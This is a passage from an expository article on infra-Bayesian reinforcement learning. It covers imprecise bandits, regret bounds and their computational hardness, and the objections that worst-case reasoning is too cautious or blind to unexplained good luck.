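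Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems in which the state doesn't change (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). When the set contains only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule, and their agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in four test problems.

They also tried it on Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque one holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold, but the researchers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

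### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorems concern bandits, which are repeated choices among "arms" with uncertain rewards. In an imprecise (or robust) bandit, each arm has a credal set of outcomes:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. An opponent picks any distribution from that arm's set.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives the reward.

Kosoy gives the example of a system that sets a city's traffic lights. The residents of one neighbourhood make a steady average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may even depend on the lights. The system has to learn the total but doesn't have to predict the split.

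Kosoy's algorithm assumes that the most favorable hypothesis still consistent with the data is true, but it assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. It therefore picks the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward and repeatedly plays that hypothesis's best arm. If the outcomes stay within what the hypothesis allows, the reward is about as high as guaranteed. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the outcomes to narrow its list of hypotheses.

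The upper bound on regret after N rounds is, up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with N,

(R/S)·Z²·W^(5/6)·√N

Here Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space and W is the number of linear equations that each hypothesis imposes. S is small if the set of allowed average outcomes barely touches the edge of what is possible. In that case, small errors in the equations matter a great deal. R measures how unevenly the equations respond to different arms. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound and may be infinite.

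The result assumes that a hypothesis restricts only the average outcome, and only through equations that depend linearly on the unknown parameters. It also assumes that the reward is convex in the outcome and not too steep. Allowing only equations rules out many natural hypotheses, such as "at least 30 per cent of trips go to the beach". Kosoy proves that allowing inequalities can make learning extremely slow. In one family of problems, regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the arms. With D = 21 that is N^0.9, and at that rate ten times as many rounds reduce the average regret per round by only about a fifth.

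Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to many other kinds of decision. They measure difficulty by roughly how much reward a learner has to risk while it can't yet tell similar hypotheses apart. They prove that if this amount shrinks too slowly as the hypotheses become more alike, no algorithm can keep regret below T^a for any fixed a < 1.

Their estimation method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor makes money if the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can keep winning for long. The market's predictions must therefore come to agree with every true hypothesis.

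| Result | Setting | Growth of regret | Fast algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | linear imprecise bandits | Z²√T | not studied |
| Appel and Kosoy | the same, with finitely many arms and outcomes | Z√T | no |
| Appel and Kosoy | robust decision processes in episodes | H√(S³AT) | no |
| Kosoy and Pathak | linear bandits whose arms and outcomes form balls | √T | yes |

The table leaves out logarithms and some other factors. In the third row, H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the formula gives a regret of 0.63 per episode after a million episodes, when an episode's guaranteed reward is at most 1. After 100 million episodes it gives 0.06. (The real constants could be larger.)

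Appel and Kosoy compare the learner with the maxmin value because the usual standard, the best action in hindsight, is too demanding. In some robust decision processes, regret against that standard must grow exponentially with episode length.

Computation speed is a separate difficulty. Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the arms and outcomes form balls. Their first version had regret of order T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T, and no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than that in this setting.

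But if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem is NP-hard, so it probably has no fast algorithm. This covers many ordinary cases, because a simplex is the usual way to represent probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. The problem is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis and only has to find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

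### The price of caution

The most common objection is that worst-case reasoning is too cautious. In one test by Aryal and colleagues, the first arm pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm because it guarantees at least 0.4. If the true probabilities are always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses an average of 0.3 per round forever, yet its maxmin regret is zero. Aryal and colleagues consider this behavior correct because an opponent could be making the first arm look attractive to exploit a switch.

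In another experiment, one arm gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but in "risky" worlds the first arm occasionally subtracts 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents in this comparison always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 99% risky | 9.6 |
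| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 0.4 |

A pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 points on average, so in risky worlds the infra-Bayesian agent typically tried it once. In safe worlds, choosing the worse arm loses 0.4 points per round, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose it about 99 times out of 100 and had little chance to discover that the better arm was safe. The agent's caution protects it against a badly wrong prior but lowers its score in every safe world, and a Bayesian agent with a good prior does at least as well in both kinds of world. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time.

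The usual defence of worst-case reasoning is that it provides a guarantee. If the world satisfies a hypothesis, the agent can count on that hypothesis's value, and best-case reasoning offers nothing comparable. How cautious the agent is also depends on its hypotheses. If the agent in the first test could also consider "the first arm pays off at least 60 per cent of the time", a learner with low regret would eventually earn at least about 0.6 whenever this was true. This is feasible with two arms, but with infinitely many, Kosoy's lower bound can apply to such inequalities.

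### Unexplained good luck

Another objection is that the guarantees allow foolish behaviour whenever the environment is more favourable than the agent's hypotheses can describe. Suppose an agent loses 10 points each time it observes a 1 and nothing when it observes a 0. It also loses 1 point each time it takes action Y, but nothing for action X. Its actions don't affect the observations, so it should always choose X. Its hypotheses only limit the probability of a 1 in each round. One foolish policy is to choose Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, then switch to X permanently once the pattern breaks.

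The policy has low regret under every hypothesis in the class. If a hypothesis keeps the chance of a 1 clearly below certainty, the pattern almost surely breaks early. If it allows 1s nearly all the time, an opponent could produce the pattern, but the agent would then lose only 6 points per round on average, compared with about 10 in an unbroken run of 1s. The worst case therefore never includes the pattern, so the regret bound doesn't penalise the policy's flaw. If the real world alternates between 0 and 1, the agent wastes a point in every round.

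A richer class can help without describing the world exactly. Suppose the observation is 1 in rounds whose number has no square factor above 1, such as 6 or 10, and 0 in the others, and a similar policy chooses Y as long as this pattern holds. The partial hypothesis "every round divisible by 4 or 9 gives a 0" is true and quite simple. Under it, an opponent could produce 1s in at most two-thirds of rounds, while the real pattern has them in about 61 per cent. The opponent loses about 0.59 points per round by sticking to the real pattern, but gains a full point by tricking the agent into choosing Y. The worst case now includes the pattern, so a learner with low regret can't have this flaw.

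The hypothesis works because it explains nearly all of the agent's good luck. In the real world, it might have to explain most of the good things that happen to the agent, including many unrelated to its task. Nobody has shown that a class of hypotheses can be rich enough for this and still small enough for an agent to use. The class would also have to be learnable, which generally means excluding environments where some mistakes can't be undone.

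One could reply that no sensible algorithm would follow such a policy. An optimistic learner like Kosoy's only takes an action that is best under some hypothesis it has not ruled out, and no hypothesis in the first example makes Y worth taking. This is a good reason to prefer some algorithms to others, but it depends on how the algorithm works, not on the regret bound, which the wasteful policy also satisfies.
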